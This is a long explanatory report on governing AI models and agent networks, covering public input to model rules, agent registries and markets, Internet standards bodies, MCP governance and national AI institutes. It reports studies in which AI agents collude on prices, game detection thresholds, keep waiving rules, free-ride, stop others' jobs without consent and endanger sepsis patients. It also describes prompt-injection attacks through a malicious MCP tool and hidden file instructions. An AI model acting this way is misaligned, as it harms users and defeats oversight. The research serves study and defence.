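The organisers also chose what people could respond to. Huang and colleagues think that their 21 opening statements made little difference among 275, which seems fair as far as the final list goes. In OpenAI's exercise, people could rank only the answers they were given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that AI-written answers are often too alike to reveal the main differences in people's values around the world. It introduces a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, made by people in five countries, between answers deliberately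 made to differ. OpenAI tried to deal with this problem by having a model generate several points of view before it wrote the answers, but the range of views still depended on the model.

People rarely had to choose between two things they wanted. Someone could agree both that AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should avoid harm, and Huang and colleagues left the model to balance the two. They acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input. OpenAI likewise notes that participants could approve of erotica without having to consider children's safety.

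The participants mainly shaped how a model talks. They did not decide whether the company should build a more powerful model, how much testing it needed or when to release it. Huang and colleagues say that their method does not cover a company's governance, and warn against treating it as suitable for that. An exercise of this kind could make a dangerous model more polite and less biased without making it safer.

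### Making the result binding

OpenAI still decides what goes into its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final version. Public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI also said that in its 2025 exercise it would be less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which users cannot override. The public therefore has the least influence over these rules.

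Some participants who used Inclusive.AI doubted that their votes would change any model. Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines, and later audits to check that developers comply.

A stricter proposal would penalise developers who cannot prove they followed the public's decision. A developer might lock up money, as Ferry's validators did, and forfeit the deposit if it failed to provide proof. Putting the burden of proof on the developer allows a much smaller penalty to deter violations. Suppose ignoring a rule saves a company 10 million dollars. If inspectors have to find violations themselves and catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 100 million dollars to deter the company. If a missing proof is itself a violation, the company is almost certain to be caught, so a penalty slightly above 10 million is enough.

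Allen and colleagues describe computers that issue a cryptographic certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular output. With such a certificate, a company could show that the model answering customers is the same one that passed an independent test, but not that the test was any good.

However, no developer could prove perfect compliance. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects and cannot cover every situation. A binding rule would therefore need a pass mark, such as a maximum number of violations in a thousand test conversations. An outside body could adapt the tests that OpenAI has published for its own rules. Precise rules would be easier to test than vague ones. Testers can check whether a model directs a suicidal user to a helpline, but they would disagree about whether it was "as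 unbiased and objective as possible", which the public's constitution also requires.

Binding rules would also need an expiry date, because opinions changed quickly in the grant projects. Participants in Collective Dialogues seem to have expected this. On average, 85 per cent supported a clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly as problems and AI's abilities change.

It might be wise to make only some of the public's decisions binding on companies. If the 2025 results had bound OpenAI, it might have had to offer tailored political persuasion. A law could let the public add restrictions but not remove safety rules, or require a company to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a proposal. The second requirement would be a small burden for OpenAI, which has already voluntarily given reasons for the proposals it turned down. It would also leave the company free to reject proposals.

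Any binding version needs someone with the power to make the company pay the penalty. A smart contract could seize a deposit, but a company would have no reason to pay one unless the law or its customers demanded it. The enforcer would probably be a government, and the order against Fable 5 showed how much a government can do to a model without consulting the public. The law would therefore have to limit the enforcer too, for instance by letting it penalise a company only for breaking rules the public had approved.

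## Rules and institutions for populations of AI agents

A constitution or a Model Spec governs how one model behaves. But people increasingly give work to groups of agents, and a group can do harm even if each agent follows its own rules. Some researchers therefore want to govern how agents interact, through registries, markets, fines and votes. These measures could cover networks in which agents have different owners and no single company can correct them all.

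### General intelligence spread over many agents

AGI may arrive as a network of agents rather than a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a "patchwork AGI", whose agents can together do whatever people can do, although no single agent can. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third write code to analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to push AI in this direction, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and cheap specialists are often good enough.

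OpenAI used a large number of AI agents for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, as Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen note in *Worse Together* (2026). But OpenAI ran the agents itself and could stop them. In a network without such an owner, general intelligence might emerge unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track the hardest tasks that groups can solve and look for clusters of agents that repeatedly work closely together.

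They propose four layers of defence:

- Market design sets the terms on which agents trade. Agents work inside a controlled environment, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or halt trading when activity surges.
- Baseline safety is the price of entry. Each agent must resist malicious instructions and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to.
- Monitoring combines software that watches the whole network with independent human overseers who can intervene.
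- Regulation adds legal liability, compulsory standards, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can gather.

The market is the most original layer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such a market can arise by design or spontaneously, and its boundary with the human economy can be sealed or open. Tomašev and colleagues want a deliberate design with a guarded boundary, although every useful link to the outside world can also let harm escape. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity in a central directory, linked to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would post a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95 per cent identical to existing entries would pay a high fee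 for cluttering everyone's searches.

If each of the four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four together would miss only one in 10,000. But the agents, AI judges and monitoring software may all run on the same few models and so tend to miss the same events, in which case the extra layers would add much less protection.

The design is only partly decentralised. Many owners trade freely, but the directory and the power to halt trading are centralised. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture this machinery and disable it or turn it into a weapon. They call for governors who remain "accountable and incorruptible", but do not explain how to get them.

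### One agent, from registration to dispute

A year earlier, *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a system with less central control. The Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS) would list AI agents in a global blockchain registry, and DAOs would make the rules. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) counts ETHOS among the first detailed governance designs specifically for autonomous agents.

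Chaffer and colleagues give the example of an agent that coordinates disaster relief. An aid organisation that built one would first register it, and the agent would receive a digital identity to hold its certificates and performance record. The agent would then need a risk tier. ETHOS would ban agents that pose an unacceptable risk, such as those for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as those that diagnose patients, would need strict audits, and moderate-risk agents, such as those for customer service, would need privacy and bias checks. Makers of minimal-risk agents, such as personal assistants, would certify their own products.

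The relief agent would probably count as high-risk, so its owner must insure it and a DAO must approve it. Governments, developers, auditors, civil society groups and users could vote in the DAO, and experts' votes might count for more on their own subject. Auditors then test the agent for bias. They can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to confirm that the agent meets a standard without seeing the underlying private data. If the agent passes, a certifying body issues a certificate that the owner cannot transfer to another agent. Once the agent is running, data services report on its actions, and validators with a stake in the system check those reports.

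After a flood, the agent sends most supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects remote villages. The villagers file a complaint, and independent verifiers examine the blockchain's record of the agent's data and decisions. If they side with the villagers, a smart contract carries out the ruling, which might be to pay compensation, fine the owner, change the agent's settings or revoke its certificate.

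The record would help establish what the agent did, but this dispute is about whether it acted fairly. Sending a lorry to a city might save more lives than sending it to a village, and a tamper-proof record cannot be used to determine how much of that benefit should be given up for fairness. The record would also include the villagers' needs only if somebody had measured them. If rulings were enforced automatically, a mistaken one could halt the agent during the flood.

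ETHOS also assigns risk tiers to agents one at a time, which works poorly for a patchwork AGI. A thousand minimal-risk agents could form a high-risk system without any of them changing tier. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that agents may work in swarms and that the framework is untested. ETHOS would also need governments to enforce its ban, because a smart contract can't stop a surveillance agent whose owner never registers it.

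### The standards that exist

Developers have built some of the parts that both proposals need, mostly for Ethereum. The ERC-8004 standard provides three registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks on their work. Under ERC-8126, agents register themselves, go through several checks and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. ERC-7857 represents an agent as a unique token, and the agent's model can stay encrypted.

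*Toward Web 4.0* found that only two of 13 standards written directly for AI agents had become final. Developers can use a standard before it is final, but few of the projects in the survey had adopted ERC-8004. PAN Network, one of the few, combines it with a payment system so that agents can find one another, agree on a price and pay.

A cryptographic identity in these registries shows only that two messages came from someone with the same key. It doesn't show who that is or whether the owner has replaced the model behind the key, so a less reliable model could inherit its predecessor's reputation.

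### Responsibility in a team

Even a perfect registry might miss the failure that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They asked five of Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

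No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it made no mistakes, the average cost would be

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The budget allowed only 14 treatments. The experiment therefore showed how far the agents would sacrifice patients to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the task into eight parts for eight programmers. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. On the first task, detecting sepsis, the programs written by teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But on a second task, recommending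 news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

Team members tended to finish their own part and leave the whole to others. They were less likely than a single agent to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Across all models, the single agent led by 24 points on the sepsis task, but by 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three differences. This diffusion of responsibility explained much less on the news task.

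Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, safety reviews by other agents, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the safety score 32 points above the ordinary team's. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the system, though it did not make them test more.

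This is awkward for decentralisation, because giving one agent authority over the rest helped, while making every agent responsible did not reliably help. In a network with many owners, nobody can simply appoint a safety lead, and few owners would let a stranger's agent rewrite their code. But the experiment covers only one company's models, working towards a common goal under a manager. It also treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with a fixed budget might prefer a different one.

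### One agent each, or one for everybody

Paliskara and colleagues came closer to an open network by having agents act for different people. In 77 scenarios, several people wanted more from a shared resource than it could provide. Either one agent served all of them, or each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best achievable result.

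| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Researchers' computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, patients' details arriving in stages | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar, patients' details arriving in stages | GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

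The causes varied. In the computing scenarios, agents became passive as teams grew. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents were bolder, and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. In another set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged meals and trips for groups in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it acted before the message arrived. ETHOS would put personal assistants in its lowest risk tier.

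Agents sometimes did better without a leader. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients alternatives in place of a same-day visit. This raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent that a shared agent achieved without the instructions. For the personal assistants, they reran failed attempts with a check that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these reruns met the request, compared with 46 per cent without the check. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference.

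Those repairs let each person keep their own agent and need only a platform that applies one rule to all, which is more encouraging for decentralised governance than the safety lead. However, the researchers had to find a different repair for each setting, and whoever runs the platform decides which rule it applies. A single shared agent also creates a political problem. In the computing scenarios, the researchers had fixed how much each job was worth. Real users would disagree about that, and the shared agent's owner could settle the disagreement in its own favour.

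Agents with separate owners may still not judge independently if they run on the same model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. When told that the larger service was working again, all nine chose it in each of 24 runs with one model, so they completed six jobs when eight were possible. They would have averaged about 7.4 if each agent had picked the smaller service at random a quarter of the time. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar effect with traffic, where 129 of 240 human participants had average travel times under 60 minutes, but no agent did.

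### Fines for collusion

Agents can also cooperate too well. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put two agents in charge of competing firms that both sold products A and B. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and in the standard version of this market the other has the opposite costs. The more the firms produce, the lower the price, which starts from $100. If they compete, the price of each product settles at

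(100 + 40 + 50) / 3 ≈ $63.

If each firm instead leaves one product to the other, the price rises to (100 + 40) / 2 = $70 and both earn about 25 per cent more. The agents could not talk to each other, but each could see what the other had produced and learn to avoid making the same product.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product, and imposed penalties from a published list. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

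| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% of runs | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% of runs | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ban alone made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties worked, but they didn't make the agents law-abiding. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

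The results may overstate how well the penalties worked, because the program looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion. It also told firms to diversify. An agent could therefore have learned to look competitive while keeping prices high. Profits fell partly because of the fines, so the figures do not show how much customers gained.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit they know about, so they want some triggers kept secret. Secrecy would make the rules harder to evade but also harder to contest. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, stress that regulators can inspect public rules without access to any company's agents. A network could publish what it forbids and the penalties,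 and conceal only how it detects violations, as tax authorities do.

### When agents can be copied or replaced

These experiments used the same agents throughout. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that studies of collusion often involve only two agents, which interact in a set way. In an open network, an owner can delete an agent that has a bad record and start a copy under another name.

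This changes the arithmetic of punishment. If collusion gains a firm $180 and the chance of being caught is 40 per cent, a penalty of $450 would normally be enough to deter it. But an owner who can abandon the agent loses only what the old identity was worth, so the condition for deterrence becomes

p × min(S, C) ≥ G,

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* the penalty, *C* the worth of the old identity and *G* the gain from colluding.

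If an agent can replace its identity for $5, a fine of $450 deters it no more than a fine of $5. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, the network fee for creating a basic programmable account on Ethereum is about 18 times the fee for a simple transfer. That is unlikely to stop anyone with much to gain.

A deposit of $450 would restore the deterrent, but would keep out people who cannot afford it. Linking each agent to a legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would make the owner liable for the fine, but it would also end anonymity and depend on governments to verify owners and collect the money.

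Removing one agent may not be enough to stop collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but had started waiving a rule they could not satisfy. They kept waiving it after the incentive to do so had gone. Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent kept its old behaviour because of its memory of earlier rounds. A network would therefore also have to clear agents' memories, and an owner could get around that by giving a saved memory to a new copy.

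A network also cannot count on agents to police one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites experiments in which agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those that did not. Traditional language models contributed 69 to 94 per cent, but models trained to reason contributed only 27 to 63 per cent and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. If more capable agents behave like this, mutual policing could weaken as AI improves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource lose out to those that don't, so the rules must bind everyone. It recommends monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences, which have helped human communities protect shared resources.

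### AI agents as voters

If a DAO makes the rules for AI agents, the agents may end up voting on them too. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) want people and machines to run shared infrastructure together. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, their paper, describes DAOs as organisations that anyone can take part in under a pseudonym and without permission. Where votes depend on tokens, an agent's tokens count as much as a person's.

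Agents could dominate votes without owning most of the tokens, because few people vote. Suppose agents hold 15 per cent of 10,000 tokens and always vote. People hold the rest but vote with only a tenth of them. The agents cast 1,500 votes and the people 850, so the agents have 64 per cent of the votes cast.

Some voting rules would strengthen this advantage. Ballandies and colleagues describe conviction voting, in which support for a proposal gains weight the longer it lasts. That favours voters that never lose interest. Under optimistic governance, a proposal passes unless enough members object, so agents could submit more proposals than people have time to read. ETHOS would reward consistent participation with a better reputation, which could bring more voting power. Unless ETHOS excluded agents from voting, agents that never missed a vote could gain influence over the DAO that decides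 their risk tiers.

Agents might also make DAOs more representative. A member with a few tokens and no time to study proposals could have an agent vote the way they would, which would raise turnout. But if many members' agents run on the same model, a single flaw in it could change the result.

No one knows how much of this is happening. *Toward Web 4.0* found only isolated studies of AI in blockchain governance, and no one seems to have measured what share of DAO votes agents cast.

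One possible safeguard is a personhood credential, which shows that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who that person is. Chaffer and colleagues mention it as a way to build trust online. A DAO could give one vote to each credential, or let only credential holders change the basic rules or shut the system down. This would stop agents from posing as voters, though people could still vote however their agents advised.

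## Internet standards bodies as a model for AI networks

Agents with different owners can work together only if their software follows common rules. The Internet has had such rules for decades. It connects billions of devices and has no owner, so advocates of decentralised AI often cite it as proof that a global network can work without a central authority.

### How the Internet does without an owner

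Several organisations are each responsible for one part of the Internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards, including protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data. Five regional registries allocate the numerical addresses that connected devices use. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates names such as example.org, so that no two owners hold the same one. Komaitis (2026) points out in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that none of these bodies runs the Internet. This arrangement is polycentric governance, in which independent authorities each have their own task and coordinate without a common superior.

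Internet security is coordinated in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the Internet, and the response was disorganised. The CERT Coordination Center opened afterwards but never became a world authority. Instead, networks, industries and countries set up their own incident-response teams, which since 1990 have shared warnings through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

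The IETF avoids voting on its standards. The chair of a working group may instead ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of the room without producing a count (Resnick, 2014, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*). The goal is "rough consensus", which exists once the group has dealt with every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. *How the IETF works* explains that under the IETF's rules 51 per cent support is too little, and the chair judges whether the group has reached rough consensus. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, for instance if the hundred have no sound technical argument.

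A Sybil attack is therefore less effective in the IETF than in a DAO, because extra people make no difference unless they bring new arguments. But the method depends heavily on the chair, and Resnick worried that the IETF was drifting away from it. Participants kept asking why they couldn't vote, and some believed that "consensus" had filled a document with bad compromises.

### From draft to adoption

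Once a working group has agreed on a draft, the IETF's steering group reviews it and an editor publishes it. Nobody has to follow the published standard. *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* (Komaitis, 2026) explains that firms complied anyway because a system that ignored the protocols could not exchange data with the others. For example, a phone that used its own addressing scheme could not open a web page.

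This pressure is strong on anyone who wants to join the Internet, but much weaker when existing members would all gain from an improvement, as the history of IPv6 shows. The original addressing system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. The IETF published its replacement, IPv6, as a draft standard in 1998 and made it a full Internet Standard in 2017. IPv6 has 2¹²⁸ addresses, more than anyone could use, but according to Tom's Hardware, people at first dismissed it as a headache to install.

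Google measures the share of its users who connect over IPv6. Ford (2022), in *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone*, reported that this share had risen from 35 to 40 per cent in a year. It took almost four more years to reach 50.1 per cent, on 28 March 2026 (Ford, 2026). At that slower pace, about 2.6 points a year, reaching the remaining half of users would take another 19 years. TechSpot reports that the share has since fallen to between 45 and 50 per cent, and that APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, puts worldwide use at 43 per cent. Uptake is also uneven around the world, according to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026).

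An operator that installs IPv6 still has to run IPv4 to reach everyone who has not upgraded. It pays for two systems, while much of the benefit comes only when others upgrade too. Firms adopted the Internet's protocols because they needed to interoperate, and the same need keeps them running IPv4.

### Would a safety standard spread the same way?

A developer can ignore a safety standard without losing any connections. Suppose a standards body published a test of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. A company that skipped the test could still sell its model, which would work as well as before. The incentives are worse than with IPv6, because an operator that upgrades early loses only money, while a developer that stops to test may lose its lead over its rivals. Chris McElroy, writing on CircleID, a website about Internet policy, asked whether technical governance matters if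 AI companies don't need interoperability.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has this weakness. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, observes that the accord does not even assign a public authority to receive reports.

Companies that control connections could supply the missing pressure to adopt standards. Web browsers warn people away from sites without a valid security certificate, so even site owners who care little about encryption install one. Banks and cloud companies could similarly refuse to deal with agents that lacked a safety certificate. But this would only affect agents that need other people's services, not a dangerous model that a company uses inside its own laboratory or an open-weights model on a criminal's computer.

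Using Internet standards bodies as a model for AI networks would also let a few large firms decide what counts as safe. *Transnational Digital Public Infrastructure, Tech Governance, and Industrial Policy*, an essay on who controls digital systems, describes the power of larger technology companies in these bodies as inordinate.

 

People take part in the IETF as individuals, but employers often pay for their time, and Resnick worked for the chip company Qualcomm when he wrote his account of humming. A firm that can send engineers to meetings for years will know the drafts well, which is a large advantage where arguments matter more than votes. Large firms can also undermine a standard after it is published, since a web standard is of little use if Google leaves it out of its browser.

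ICANN has a different kind of leverage because domain names must be unique and it coordinates the only list of them that everyone uses. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok objects that AI has no such shared resource, that it has no equivalent of the fees that fund ICANN, and that nobody wants "one world, one AI". A company can build a new model without needing a place on any shared list.

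Authority over a list also needs a check. *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a reply to Mok in CircleID by an unsuccessful applicant for the .africa domain, describes more than a dozen challenges to ICANN's decisions under its independent review process. One applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied its applications for .INC, .LLC and .LLP. The writer has an obvious grievance, but a review that an applicant can win without getting the decision changed is a poor model for decisions about AI.

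### Komaitis's case for connected expertise

In September 2026 more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for stronger controls on frontier AI. They wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of capability. Komaitis considers the testing, evaluation and reporting essential but has doubts about the proposed institution.

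Komaitis's main concern is that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them, because a few companies control most of the computing power, money and expertise. Komaitis proposes building expertise in many countries and then connecting it, as the incident-response teams did. For example, a researcher in Nairobi may notice a local-language risk that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Evaluators elsewhere should be able to compare that finding with their own and repeat the test. This would require common methods, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation for evaluators and controlled access to models. Komaitis sees the national AI institutes as the start of such a network.

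Komaitis concedes that AI is a very different technology with a far more concentrated architecture, and does not propose copying the IETF or ICANN. The Internet's technical expertise was spread out from early on, whereas AI has few independent experts and concentrated infrastructure. The Internet's own infrastructure has also become concentrated, as Komaitis (2026) points out in *The internet was designed to have no centre*, so standards bodies evidently did not prevent concentration there.

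The comparison with FIRST is more convincing for sharing warnings than for acting on them. When one team reports a software flaw, other network operators have reason to fix it because their own machines are at risk, but a warning about an AI model goes to a developer that may profit from ignoring it. Incident-response teams can also inspect their own networks, while evaluators can't examine a closed model unless its owner gives them access.

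Ten evaluators who use different methods and find the same danger are harder to dismiss than one, but somebody still needs the authority to delay the release. Komaitis leaves rules and accountability to governments, so a network of experts could supply the evidence and governments could decide, either alone or through the institution Komaitis doubts.

### Who controls the protocols for agents

An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, complained that AI has no standards body like the IETF. The closest counterpart so far is the group that maintains the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI models use outside tools such as databases and calendars.

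Companies have a strong reason to share such a protocol. If 10 AI applications each needed a separate connector for each of 1,000 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, or 1,010 in all. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, jointly released an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that ChatGPT and Claude both support it.

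MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched that foundation in December 2025. The fees below, from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Membership | Fee | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each of eight members |
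| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000–$75,000 | May nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free | No vote or board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed its eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a seat on the Technical Committee, which reviews new projects. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon.

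The foundation had 305 members by October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). They include Stanford University, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the US government's standards institute, NIST, but all three are Associates. Companies hold the votes, even though the membership is multi-stakeholder. Anyone may watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and members in any tier can join working groups.

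Anyone can propose a technical change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a maintainer has to sponsor it. A group of Core Maintainers discusses and votes on proposals every two weeks. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers, a role the governance rules call "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Seats belong to individuals rather than companies, but both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation.

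The other companies' main protection is that they can fork MCP, because its licence lets anyone copy it. If Anthropic's employees used their veto to favour Claude, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could start a rival version, and many toolmakers would probably follow them to reach those companies' customers. Small developers can't make the same threat.

Since June 2025, a separate Linux Foundation project has looked after A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, according to MCPowered's *Agentic AI Foundation*.

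### What the protocols require

MCP's largest recent revision spread much faster than IPv6. According to the AI Alliance, the maintainers announced a draft on 21 May 2026. They released the final version on 28 July, and updated software in four programming languages came out the same day. Cloudflare supported the new version immediately. Features that the maintainers are retiring will keep working for at least a year. Companies that adopted the revision could run their services more cheaply and reliably without waiting for everyone else to adopt it.

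The revision also tightened security. When an agent's software asks for access to an account, a login server sends it a code that it exchanges for permission. An attacker can trick software that uses several login servers into sending the code to the wrong server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes state that the software must now check which server sent the code, using an existing IETF standard.

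The same release requires certain requests to carry labels naming the tool they call. Developers who leave out the labels will soon find out, because systems that sort traffic by label cannot handle the requests properly. The software still works without the security check, however, so developers who leave it out may notice nothing until an attack. Interoperability therefore enforces the labelling requirement much better than the security check, even though both are in the same standard.

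Other protections are optional. In May, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and that developers could leave out authorisation. IntuitionLabs (2026) found that this was still true in September. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool. The malicious tool gave harmless instructions at first, then replaced them with ones that made the agent expose the user's messages without asking. According to MCP's documentation, developers should obtain users' consent, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

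Rules on identity are also limited. Each request now includes the name and version of the program that sent it, but this does not prove who owns the agent or whom it is acting for. An optional extension lets an employer control which tools its staff can connect to. Engineers from GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for untrusted or sensitive data. These labels were still drafts on the Model Context Protocol site in May and do not appear among the changes announced in July. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* concludes that the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

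MCP's rules, unlike Bittensor's, apply to products built on frontier models, including ChatGPT and Claude. But they govern only how those models connect to tools. They don't limit how capable a model may be, and an agent with valid permission can still harm people outside the transaction.

Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, want a new layer of the Internet's architecture to protect people's control over what AI agents do for them. The Agentic AI Foundation has a working group on part of this problem, including how agents can act independently while a person stays involved. The group sends its proposals to the foundation's board and Technical Committee, where companies that sell agents hold most of the seats.

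## Networks of national institutes and United Nations bodies

Standards bodies can publish safety tests, but only governments can require developers to pass them. Since 2024, governments have set up three international structures for AI: a network of national testing institutes, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and an annual UN conference. No state can make decisions alone in any of them, but they have no power to give companies orders.

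### Ten institutes that compare methods

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are public bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said that the American member would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

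The network's members run tests together and try to agree on methods. Any power to demand access to a model or delay its release has to come from a member's own law. The network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose a test, bring out a model's full ability, keep results comparable and record what happened. Such guidance is useful because two institutes may disagree about how dangerous a model is if they give it different tools or different amounts of time.

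The French institute added that evaluators who are short of time or computing power should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

### A joint test of AI agents

It is hard to name such a decision for the network's third joint exercise, which nine members carried out in 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which the UK led a part on cyberattacks and Singapore one on fraud and leaks of private information.

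In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were easy to get wrong by accident, such as sending information to someone who shares a name with several other people. All the tools were simulated. People marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and two other models did the same to test whether AI could do the judging.

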